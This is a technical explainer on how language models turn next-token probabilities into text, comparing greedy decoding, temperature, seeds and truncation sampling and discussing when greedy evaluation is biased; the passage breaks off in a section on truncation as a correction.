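# Greedy decoding, random seeds and the meaning of determinism in generative models

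## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A much simpler program, the decoder, picks one item, adds it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the network. The decoder can pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable item, which is called greedy decoding. Programmers who want random picks but repeatable output can fix the seed, the number from which the computer's random number generator starts. People call both practices "deterministic", but greedy decoding removes the randomness from the picks, while fixing the seed makes the random picks repeatable.

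Fixing the random seed is easy to confuse with setting the temperature to zero. In March 2026, readers of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, were discussing an article about AI-generated contributions to Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. One thread was partly about whether a prompt could serve as a program's source code, which would be easier to argue if the same prompt always gave the same program. In *Preferred form of modification*, neggles (2026) wrote that it does, given the same model, seed and type of device. Another reader, koverstreet, disagreed, saying that a model will run that way at "temperature = 0", but that people generally don't want this because a little noise often gives better results.

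geofft then pointed out that temperature zero and a fixed seed are two different settings. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most likely token. With a fixed seed and a temperature above zero, it sometimes takes less likely tokens, but it takes the same ones on every rerun if the hardware and the rest of the set-up stay the same. Another reader, phm, tested a fixed seed on a laptop with llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. phm ran the prompt "Hello!" twice at a temperature of 20 with the seed 12345, and the replies matched for seven words, at which point phm stopped the second run. This is weak evidence, though at so high a temperature two independent runs would probably have diverged sooner.

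So koverstreet was wrong about seeds. neggles's "always" was a little too strong, since small differences in arithmetic between machines or programs can change the result. In the same thread, excors (2026) described the mechanism in three steps, each simple enough to do by hand: the model computes probabilities deterministically, temperature adjusts them, and a pseudo-random generator makes a weighted pick.

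### From text to scores

A model's vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no meaning on its own.

In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate the logits for a toy customer-support agent. The text so far is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has only four tokens, one for each action the agent might take: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. (A real model would need several tokens to write a command such as "lookup_order".) The network condenses the text so far into a short list of numbers, here 1.0 and 0.5. Each token also has its own list, which is set during training and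 doesn't change while the model is in use. For "look up", that list is 2.0 and 1.0. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, so the logit for "look up" is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same arithmetic, plus a constant of 0.1 for "escalate", gives the other three tokens logits of 1.35, 1.0 and -1.0.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to one. With the temperature T included, the probability of token i is

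$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where z_i is the logit of that token and the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. At T = 1 the four exponentials are about 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, and the probabilities come out at 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. This list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next, is the next-token distribution.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy example, the top-two margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, is 1.15. This makes "look up" a little over three times as probable as "escalate".

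### What temperature does

Temperature divides all the logits before softmax acts on them, and so it stretches or shrinks those gaps. Hydari and Iqbal compute the toy distribution at three settings:

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so "look up" goes from about three times as probable as "escalate" to about ten times. Doubling the temperature instead takes the square root of the ratio, which lowers it to about 1.8. Neither change alters the ranking of the tokens or reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. At T = 1 the formula returns the distribution the network learned in training, which makes it the natural reference point for describing distortion.

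At a temperature of zero, the formula would require division by zero, so software that offers "temperature 0" usually takes the token with the highest logit instead. This matches the limit of the formula except when tokens tie for the highest logit, because the top token's probability approaches one as T approaches zero. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if two tokens tie, the limit would split the probability evenly between them, whereas the software typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

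### Choosing a token

Given the distribution at temperature 1, a greedy decoder chooses "look up" every time. The other three probabilities don't affect the result as long as each is lower than that of "look up". If they were 0.36, 0.002 and 0.001, the decoder would still make the same choice.

Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token with exactly the probability that the network gives it. Over a thousand draws, it would choose "look up" about 637 times, "escalate" about 202 times, "ask" about 142 times and "deny" about 19 times. Aboulalaâ pictures this as throwing a dart at random at a line that the probabilities have cut into pieces of different lengths. The dart misses the longest piece, "look up", more than a third of the time. In the same picture, greedy decoding "throws no dart and takes the largest piece".

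A sampled agent sends roughly one refund dispute in five to a human and occasionally refuses outright, while a greedy agent does neither. Someone who watched only the greedy agent could not tell that the network gave refusal any probability.

Some methods compromise between these two by cutting off the unlikely end of the distribution and sampling from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the toy example, top-k with k = 2 leaves "look up" at about 0.76 and "escalate" at about 0.24, while top-p with p = 0.9 removes only "deny". Greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that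 temperature makes no difference in that case.

Truncation methods exclude unlikely tokens because the small risk of drawing a bad one at each step adds up. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 steps, plain sampling, which has no truncation, is then practically certain to draw at least one of them, and the model has to continue the text from that mistake. *COMS 4705*, Columbia University's lecture notes on language processing, describes each truncation method as a guess about what is wrong with the model's learned distribution, and adds that plain sampling needs less correction as models improve.

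Truncation probably also explains why a third run in phm's demonstration, at a temperature of 20 million, still produced a polite greeting. At that temperature, all the candidate tokens are almost equally likely, so a draw from the full vocabulary would have produced gibberish. llama.cpp had presumably discarded nearly all the tokens before the draw.

### The loop, and where the network ends

Each step produces one token. To write a paragraph, the system appends that token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and chooses the next token. It repeats this until it chooses a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The text that greedy decoding produces this way is called the greedy path.

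Each chosen token becomes part of the input to the next step, so a single different token can change the rest of the text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different 20-token continuations. No one can list the probabilities of that many texts. The network specifies them indirectly, one next-token distribution at a time, and each run of the loop produces one text.

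The loop has two parts, a network and a decoder, and much of the argument on LWN came from treating them as one. The network maps a text to a distribution. It applies the same multiplications in the same order each time and, after training, contains no deliberate source of chance. (Engineers often switch off random parts of the network during training, but they disable this for use.) The decoder maps the distribution to a token, and chance enters at this step, if at all. Hydari and Iqbal therefore find it imprecise to call such a model inherently stochastic, since the same network can run with a decoder that uses chance or one that doesn't. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of tutoring software, similarly notes that temperature changes how widely the decoder explores the distribution without changing the model's learned knowledge.

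The choice of decoder matters because the network does not supply a "best" word. Aboulalaâ compares a language model with a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs under a fixed set of labels. The user of a classifier normally takes the top label and ignores the other probabilities. In text generation, the whole distribution is the output, including the unlikely tokens, and picking a token is a separate decision. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats every decoder as a way of replacing the network's distribution with a new one. On that view, greedy decoding puts all the weight on the most probable token, which is about as large a change as a decoder can make without ranking any token above a more probable one.

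Users cannot always choose the sampling settings. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for programmers who use their models, and several of the most advanced models now accept no other value. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Anthropic's Claude models dropped with Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer who tried to set the temperature of a GPT-5 model to 0.1 posted an error message showing that the model accepts only the default of 1. With models like these, an evaluator cannot get greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero.

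### Bias, repeatability and prediction

The randomness in a decoder almost always comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a long series of numbers that look random but depend only on its starting state. The seed sets this state and so determines every number the generator produces. A sampler with a fixed seed will therefore make the same choices again, as long as the network gives it the same probabilities.

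Two terms from statistics describe what can go wrong when someone measures a model through its output. Bias is the difference between the average result of a measuring procedure and the quantity it is meant to measure. Variance is how much a measurement scatters around its own average when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning has bias and no variance, and its perfect consistency gives the owner no hint of the error. (When excors wrote that temperature "biases the probabilities", the word meant only that temperature shifts them.)

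Three more terms describe the system itself. It is deterministic if its complete input and internal state fix its output. It is repeatable if someone who runs it again under the stated conditions gets the same result. It is predictable if someone can say, with useful accuracy, what it will do on an input before running it. A deterministic system may not be repeatable in practice if the stated conditions omit something that affects the output. A system can also be deterministic and repeatable without being predictable.

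A reader called gf2p8affineqb also raised predictability on LWN, replying to geofft that "determinism isn't the only point". The reader argued that other programming tools follow formal rules, so a small change to the input has a predictable, local effect, whereas no one can predict in that way how changing a prompt will affect a model's output. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog post by a programmer, makes a similar argument that even if compilers were random and language models deterministic, people would still have to review the code that the models write.

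An evaluator can remove chance from the decoder by setting the temperature to zero or fixing a seed, but the resulting text may no longer represent the distribution that the network computed. It is also unclear what "deterministic" means here. It could mean that the model will give the same answer tomorrow, that it will give the same answer on another machine, or that the evaluator can know something about how it will answer a new question.

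## What greedy decoding selects and what it leaves out

An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero usually wants the model's most likely output, but that phrase can mean three different things, and one model can give a different result for each. The greedy path is the text produced by taking the most probable token at every step. The mode is the most probable whole text. The most probable answer is the conclusion with the highest total probability, summed over all the texts that reach it.

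### One model, three "most likely" outputs

Suppose a model has to answer a question, and its first token can be A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.36, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20. A can continue in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and both of the resulting texts give the answer X in different words. B leads to just one text, which answers Y. C and D also lead to one text each, and both of those answer Z. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

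| Text | Calculation | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first wording | 0.36 × 0.6 | 0.216 | X |
| A, second wording | 0.36 × 0.4 | 0.144 | X |
| B | 0.24 × 1 | 0.240 | Y |
| C | 0.20 × 1 | 0.200 | Z |
| D | 0.20 × 1 | 0.200 | Z |

Greedy decoding picks A and then the more probable wording, which produces a text with probability 0.216 that gives the answer X. The mode, or most probable single text, is the one that starts with B. It has probability 0.24 and gives the answer Y. The most probable answer is Z, with a total probability of 0.40 over all the texts that give it, compared with 0.36 for X and 0.24 for Y.

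Greedy decoding misses the mode because it commits to A before the probability of A divides between two texts. The mode misses the most probable answer because Z has two texts, and each is less probable than the one text for Y. Someone who ran this model greedily a thousand times would see X a thousand times, although the model gives X a probability of only 36%. (Whether that counts as bias depends on what the person meant to measure.)

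Greedy decoding can also miss the mode in real models. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that it did so for 73.6% of the sentences they gave to a translation model.

### Two ways to lower the temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Software does this one token at a time. In principle, it could instead raise the probabilities of whole texts to the power 1/T and rescale across all possible texts. At T = 1 the two procedures agree, but below that they diverge, as the probabilities of the three answers show:

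| Temperature | Token by token: X, Y, Z | Whole texts: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360, 0.240, 0.400 | 0.360, 0.240, 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.485, 0.216, 0.299 | 0.329, 0.281, 0.390 |
| 0.1 | 0.978, 0.017, 0.005 | 0.211, 0.596, 0.193 |
| Approaching 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Lowering the temperature at each token makes sampling approach the greedy path. At the first step, only the probabilities 0.36 for A and 0.24 for the alternative matter, and the ratio between them grows without limit as the temperature falls. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts makes sampling approach the mode, because the mode has probability 0.24 and the greedy text has 0.216.

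The two procedures differ in how they rescale probabilities. At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities of A's two texts and adding them gives 0.36² × (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.1296 × 0.52. The factor of 0.52 lowers A's total because its probability is split between two texts. Token-by-token sampling removes this factor by rescaling the two continuations to sum to one. Neither procedure tends to Z, although Z is the most probable answer at the start. With ordinary temperature sampling, X is already more probable than Z at T = 0.5.

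Lowering the temperature can even make texts less probable on average, because it acts on one token at a time. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, observed this at very low temperatures in Pythia 70M, a very small open model. They generated 20,480 short continuations of one prompt at each temperature and computed how probable each continuation would be at temperature 1. Suppose one first token has a probability of 55% but leads to four equally probable texts, at 13.75% each, while another has 45% and leads to a single text. Lowering the temperature favors the 55% token, so the model produces the 45% text less often and the 13.75% texts more often.

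Ties can also affect the result. Suppose A and B both have a probability of 0.30 in the original example. As the temperature approaches zero, token-by-token sampling picks each half the time, so half of its outputs are a text of probability 0.18, which answers X, and half are a text of probability 0.30, which answers Y. Greedy decoding breaks the tie by vocabulary order, and that order determines the answer. Sharpening whole texts involves no tie here, because the text of probability 0.30 is more likely than any other. If two whole texts did tie for the mode, each would have a probability of one half in the limit.

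### Why the most probable text is untypical

The most probable text can be quite unlike what a model usually produces. Aboulalaâ compares the problem to tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Because the tosses are independent, greedy decoding gives the most probable sequence, which is all heads. In 100 tosses, the probability of that sequence is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. About 94% of the time, 100 tosses include between 5 and 15 tails, but someone who saw only the most probable sequence might conclude that the coin always lands heads.

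In information theory, the sequences that together hold nearly all the probability in cases like this form the "typical set". A sequence's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the sequence belongs to the typical set if its surprise per toss is close to the entropy, which is the average surprise of a toss. The entropy of this coin is 0.469 bits. A sequence with exactly ten tails has that same surprise per toss, while the all-heads sequence has only 0.152 bits per toss.

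Tokens in a text are not independent, but their probabilities multiply in the same way. Aboulalaâ supposes that the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. A sampler then picks something else 55% of the time. It stays on the greedy path for seven steps about once in 268 attempts and for ten steps about once in 2,937. For 100 steps, the probability is about 2 × 10^-35. (The probabilities printed in the paper are lower, apparently because the calculation used 0.42 instead of 0.45.)

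Any particular long text is extremely unlikely to be sampled, so rarity alone is not a good objection to the greedy path. The more important difference is that the greedy path takes the most probable token at every step, while a sampled text contains some unlikely tokens, just as a run of coin tosses contains some tails.

### When the most probable text is empty

In an extreme example from machine translation, Stahlberg and Byrne found the mode, the translation the model considered most probable, for each of 2,169 English sentences translated into German. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their search could therefore abandon a partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete translation so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was an empty translation,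 consisting of the model's end marker with no words before it.

Greedy decoding's translations scored 29.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one, scored 30.3 when it kept ten. The most probable translations under the model scored only 2.1. Greedy decoding worked tolerably well on this model partly because it often failed to find the most probable text.

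An empty text can be the most probable output because it has only one token, the end marker. If each of the 20 tokens in a full translation has a probability of 0.7, the translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an immediate end marker with a probability of 0.001 is more probable. Length mattered in the experiment, where the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

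Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to searching for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence. The models produced at least one empty sample for between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair and the test set. For those sentences, an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The samples also matched human translations reasonably well in length and word use, whereas beam search usually produced translations that were too short.

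The models also spread their probability thinly. On sentences from the same source as the training data, the distinct translations in 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, which came from a different source, they covered less than 1%. When probability is spread this thinly, which translation is most probable is nearly a matter of chance.

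Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good possible abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty text. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad output becomes the mode if that fraction exceeds about 8 in 10^30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the model's mode will be bad, but sampling will produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

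Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and found an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. Their argument means that an empty mode is not by itself evidence that a model is bad, though it does not show that any of these models were good.

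### Choosing a text as a decision

The mode is still the right choice when only an exact match counts. Suppose the model's distribution correctly describes which text someone will turn out to have wanted, and a decoder gets one point for matching that text exactly and zero otherwise. Each text's expected score is then its probability, so the mode has the highest expected score. But this rule gives every inexact match zero, so a translation that uses "big" where the wanted one has "large" scores the same as a blank page.

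Minimum Bayes risk decoding lets the user choose a more sensible score. It selects

$$y^* = \arg\max_h \sum_y P(y)\,u(y,h)$$

where P(y) is the model's probability for text y, and u(y,h) is the value of producing h when y is the text that someone wanted. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the mode. If u is 1 whenever two texts give the same final answer, the best choices in the A-B-C-D example are the texts that start with C and D. Each has an expected score of 0.40, because each also gets credit for the other. Two of the three meanings of "most likely" are therefore the same rule with different scores. Greedy decoding has a narrower aim: at each step it maximizes the chance of matching the next token, given the tokens it has already chosen.

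No computer can sum over every possible text, so Eikema and Aziz sampled 30 translations of each sentence. They measured each translation's similarity to all 30 with an automatic metric called METEOR and kept the one with the highest average. An empty translation does badly under this rule because it resembles none of the others. For Nepali and Sinhala, the method scored 26.0 on the test sentences, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For German, where the models had far more training data, it scored 34.4, compared with 37.1 for beam search. Single samples did worse than either method, averaging 21.8 for Nepali and Sinhala and 23.6 for German.

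### Repetitive text

Greedy decoding rarely produces an empty text, but its characteristic failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoder. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is for the model. A perplexity of 12 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 12 equally likely tokens.

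| Source of text | Repetitive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Holtzman and colleagues found that text from greedy decoding was far more predictable than human text. Text from plain sampling repeated itself about as rarely as human text, but it was less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. The researchers suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which would keep human text away from the most probable words.

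They also found that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it appears, so a loop strengthens itself. If the next token of the loop has a 99% probability at every step, a sampler has a 63% chance of leaving the loop within 100 tokens, but a greedy decoder will never leave it. Training data also contributes. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation, across five datasets, between repetition in the training text and in the output.

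### Loops at temperature zero in newer models

Loops became less common as models and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a long phrase, appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Both were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

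Such "student" models can loop much more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

One explanation for looping is that the student fails to learn which step makes progress. Suppose its teacher takes that step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the student cannot tell the right step from four others, training leads it to split the 70% among the five, at 14% each. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. A greedy decoder therefore restates the fact, reaches much the same decision again, and makes the same choice. Greedy decoding here exaggerates a real flaw in the student. Raising the temperature breaks the loop but does not repair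 the flaw, and the OpenThinker students still wrote longer solutions than their teacher at high temperatures.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured runaway output in a different setting. The study used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on questions about documents. A program generated the documents from a database of known facts, so it could also check the answers automatically. Roig ran each configuration eight times at each of four temperatures, and counted a response as runaway if it reached the maximum length. These are some of the most affected models:

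| Model | Context length (tokens) | Runaway at T = 0 | Runaway at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 0.20% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 128,000 | 2.96% | 0.37% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 0.05% |

Most models had almost no runaway responses at 32,000 tokens, so a short test could easily miss the problem. Some responses that reached the length limit may have been long rather than looping, but that would not readily explain why the runaway rate fell so consistently as the temperature rose. Roig tested no closed models, such as Claude, Gemini or the GPT series, so these rates may not apply to them.

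### Where greedy decoding does well

In the same study, greedy decoding (temperature zero) gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would have the highest accuracy in about 22 or 23.

Roig also reports that a higher temperature was best at preventing invented answers in 48 of the 90 combinations, and treats this as evidence against always using zero. But this count compares three higher temperatures with one. By chance, one of the three would be best in about 68 combinations, so zero did better than chance on this measure too. The effects were mostly small, and changing the temperature rarely moved a model's overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

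Greedy decoding tends to suit tasks that leave little room for variation, such as answering questions about a document. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem in tasks where the input largely determines the output, such as translation and summarization, than in open-ended writing, such as stories. Similarly, Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

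If a text has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half at its step, because multiplying by the other tokens' probabilities can only lower the total. Greedy decoding therefore selects that text. The text is also the mode, and its answer is the most probable answer, so all three meanings of "most likely" coincide.

Greedy decoding can also remove scattered errors. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story would contain ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 would contain none. The correct spelling is more probable at each word, so both the mode and the greedy output would be free of errors. This works only while each error is less probable than the correct choice. In a repetition loop, the error is the most probable token, so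 greedy decoding selects it every time.

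## Whether greedy decoding is biased, and relative to what

Greedy decoding can remove a model's scattered mistakes or make the same mistake every time, so it can make a model look better or worse than it usually is. Whether this counts as bias depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. One common target is the model's average score over plain samples. A researcher could approximate it by drawing a very large number of answers at temperature 1, scoring each one and taking the mean. In symbols, the target is

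$$\mu = \sum_y P(y)\,s(y)$$

where P(y) is the model's probability for text y and s(y) is that text's score. Greedy decoding scores a single text, the greedy path g. As long as the arithmetic is the same on every run, the score is too, so its variance is zero and its bias is

$$\text{bias} = s(g) - \mu$$

### The size and sign of the bias

In the A-B-C-D example, greedy decoding always answers X. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the bias depends on which answer is correct:

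| Correct answer | Greedy score | Average over plain samples | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 |
| Y | 0 | 0.24 | -0.24 |
| Z | 0 | 0.40 | -0.40 |

Greedy decoding overstates how often the model gives the chosen answer when sampled and understates how often it gives the others, so the model's score is too high when the chosen answer is right and too low when it is wrong. With right-or-wrong scoring, the greedy score on a question has to be 0 or 1, so the bias is zero only if the model is always right or always wrong.

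These errors can cancel over a whole test. Suppose a model answers each question with one token, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. It gives the right answer a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions and 40% on each of another 100. Greedy decoding scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as the expected score from plain sampling. The overall score is unbiased even though the score on every question is off by 40 percentage points. If all 200 questions were like the first set, greedy decoding would score 100%, while sampling would average 60%.

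Greedy decoding distorts measured answer rates most when a model's preference is small. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 51% and "no" with probability 49%. Greedy decoding gives "yes" every time, so an evaluator would record a "yes" rate of 100%. A second model with a 49% probability of "yes" would score 0%, even though the two models differ by only two percentage points. A third model with a 99% probability of "yes" would score 100%, the same as the first.

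Aboulalaâ makes the same point about continuing a text. If a continuation is correct in 45% of similar contexts, writing it 45% of the time is right, and always writing it over-represents it. Aboulalaâ therefore recommends plain sampling for anyone studying the model's distribution.

Plain sampling is not the best choice for every task. Someone who faces a 51% chance of rain every day may be right to carry an umbrella every day, but would be wrong to record that it rains every day. Similarly, a user who wants one correct answer may do best with the model's most probable answer, even though that answer alone misrepresents how the model's probability is spread.

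Zero variance also has some value. Statisticians often compare measuring procedures by their mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. A single plain sample has no bias, but with right-or-wrong scoring its variance is μ(1 − μ). If the model is right 90% of the time and the greedy answer is right, the greedy score has an error of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for one sample, and it takes an average of ten samples to do better. If the model is right only 51% of the time, the errors are 0.240 for greedy decoding and 0.250 for one sample, so averaging two samples is enough. Averaging more samples keeps reducing the error, but repeating the greedy run does not.

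### The model's own distribution as the baseline

One objection to calling greedy decoding biased is that bias must be measured against an unbiased baseline, and a language model may not have one. The network produces no text without a decoder, so anyone who makes this claim is treating some other decoder as neutral.

The best case for plain sampling at temperature 1 comes from how developers train the network. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, computed at temperature 1. Suppose a certain word comes next in 70% of similar contexts. A network that gives it a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61. Giving it 0.50 raises the loss to 0.69, and giving it 0.99 raises it to 1.39, because the loss is then very large in the other 30% of cases. Training therefore pushes the probabilities toward the real frequencies,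 and plain sampling reproduces those probabilities.

A temperature of 1 has no other significance. If a developer doubled all of a network's logits and told users to sample at temperature 2, every text would have the same probability as before.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because developers usually train it further to earn rewards, for example from human ratings. According to Aboulalaâ, one common method ideally makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old distribution. Suppose two responses start at 50% each, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The response with the higher reward becomes about 7.4 times as probable as the other, so the split is about 88% to 12%. The decoder is still plain sampling at temperature 1, but the probabilities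 are no longer estimates of how often people write each response.

They are still the probabilities that the network computes, so they remain a good baseline for an evaluator who wants to know what training put into the network, including any effects of the rewards.

### The deployed settings as the baseline

An evaluator may care less about the network than about the product people use. If a company runs its customer-service agent with greedy decoding, customers see only greedy outputs. The greedy score is then the right target, and a greedy test has no bias. Plain sampling would mislead here because it would include answers that no customer will receive.

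Many products use a setting between greedy decoding and plain sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 and uses the same temperature in its web interface. With those settings, X, Y and Z in the A-B-C-D example have probabilities of 0.44, 0.23 and 0.33. If Z is correct, both tests are biased relative to the product's score, which greedy decoding understates by 0.33 and plain sampling overstates by 0.07.

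This baseline is easy to justify but can be hard to use. Aboulalaâ notes that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose those products' sampling settings. Outsiders can still estimate a product's average score by using it many times, but they cannot reproduce its decoder elsewhere. An open-weight model may also have no single deployed setting, since anyone who downloads it can choose their own.

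### The training samples as the baseline

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses to training problems, and the developer's software adjusts the network to make well-rewarded responses more probable. The goal is to raise the average reward over sampled responses. If the developer samples at temperature 1 without truncation, this average is exactly μ, with the reward as the score.

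Reinforcement learning can raise this average without changing the greedy score. Suppose Z is the correct answer in the A-B-C-D example, and training changes the first-token probabilities as follows:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Average score | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partway | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Slightly later | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1 |

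The average rises steadily, but the greedy score stays at zero until C overtakes A, then jumps to one. Someone who tracked only greedy answers would miss the improvement before the jump.

Sampling also determines which unfinished texts the model is trained to continue. A reasoning model trained on sampled text has been trained to recover from the odd turns that sampling produces, but may have had little training on the unusually predictable text that greedy decoding produces. This would be one reason to regard the training settings as the model's normal conditions.

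Some indirect evidence suggests that such settings matter. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 because the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Aboulalaâ similarly writes that developers of several recent models tune the decoder together with the later stages of training. Neither source gives the temperature used in reinforcement learning, so this evidence is consistent with the argument but does not prove it.

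The main weakness of this baseline is that the settings under which a model performs best are not necessarily the ones an evaluator should test. If users can run a model at a low temperature and it loops there, the looping is part of how the model behaves. Still, the training settings explain why greedy decoding might be an unusually poor guide to what a reasoning model can do.

The claim that greedy decoding is biased is incomplete without a stated target. Greedy decoding is biased relative to the model's distribution at temperature 1 on nearly every question where the model's score varies, but it is unbiased relative to a product that also decodes greedily.

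### Truncation as a correction

Plain sampling can itself be biased if the target is human text. The training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to a token that then appears, so the network learns to keep a little probability on almost everything. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)\,Q$$

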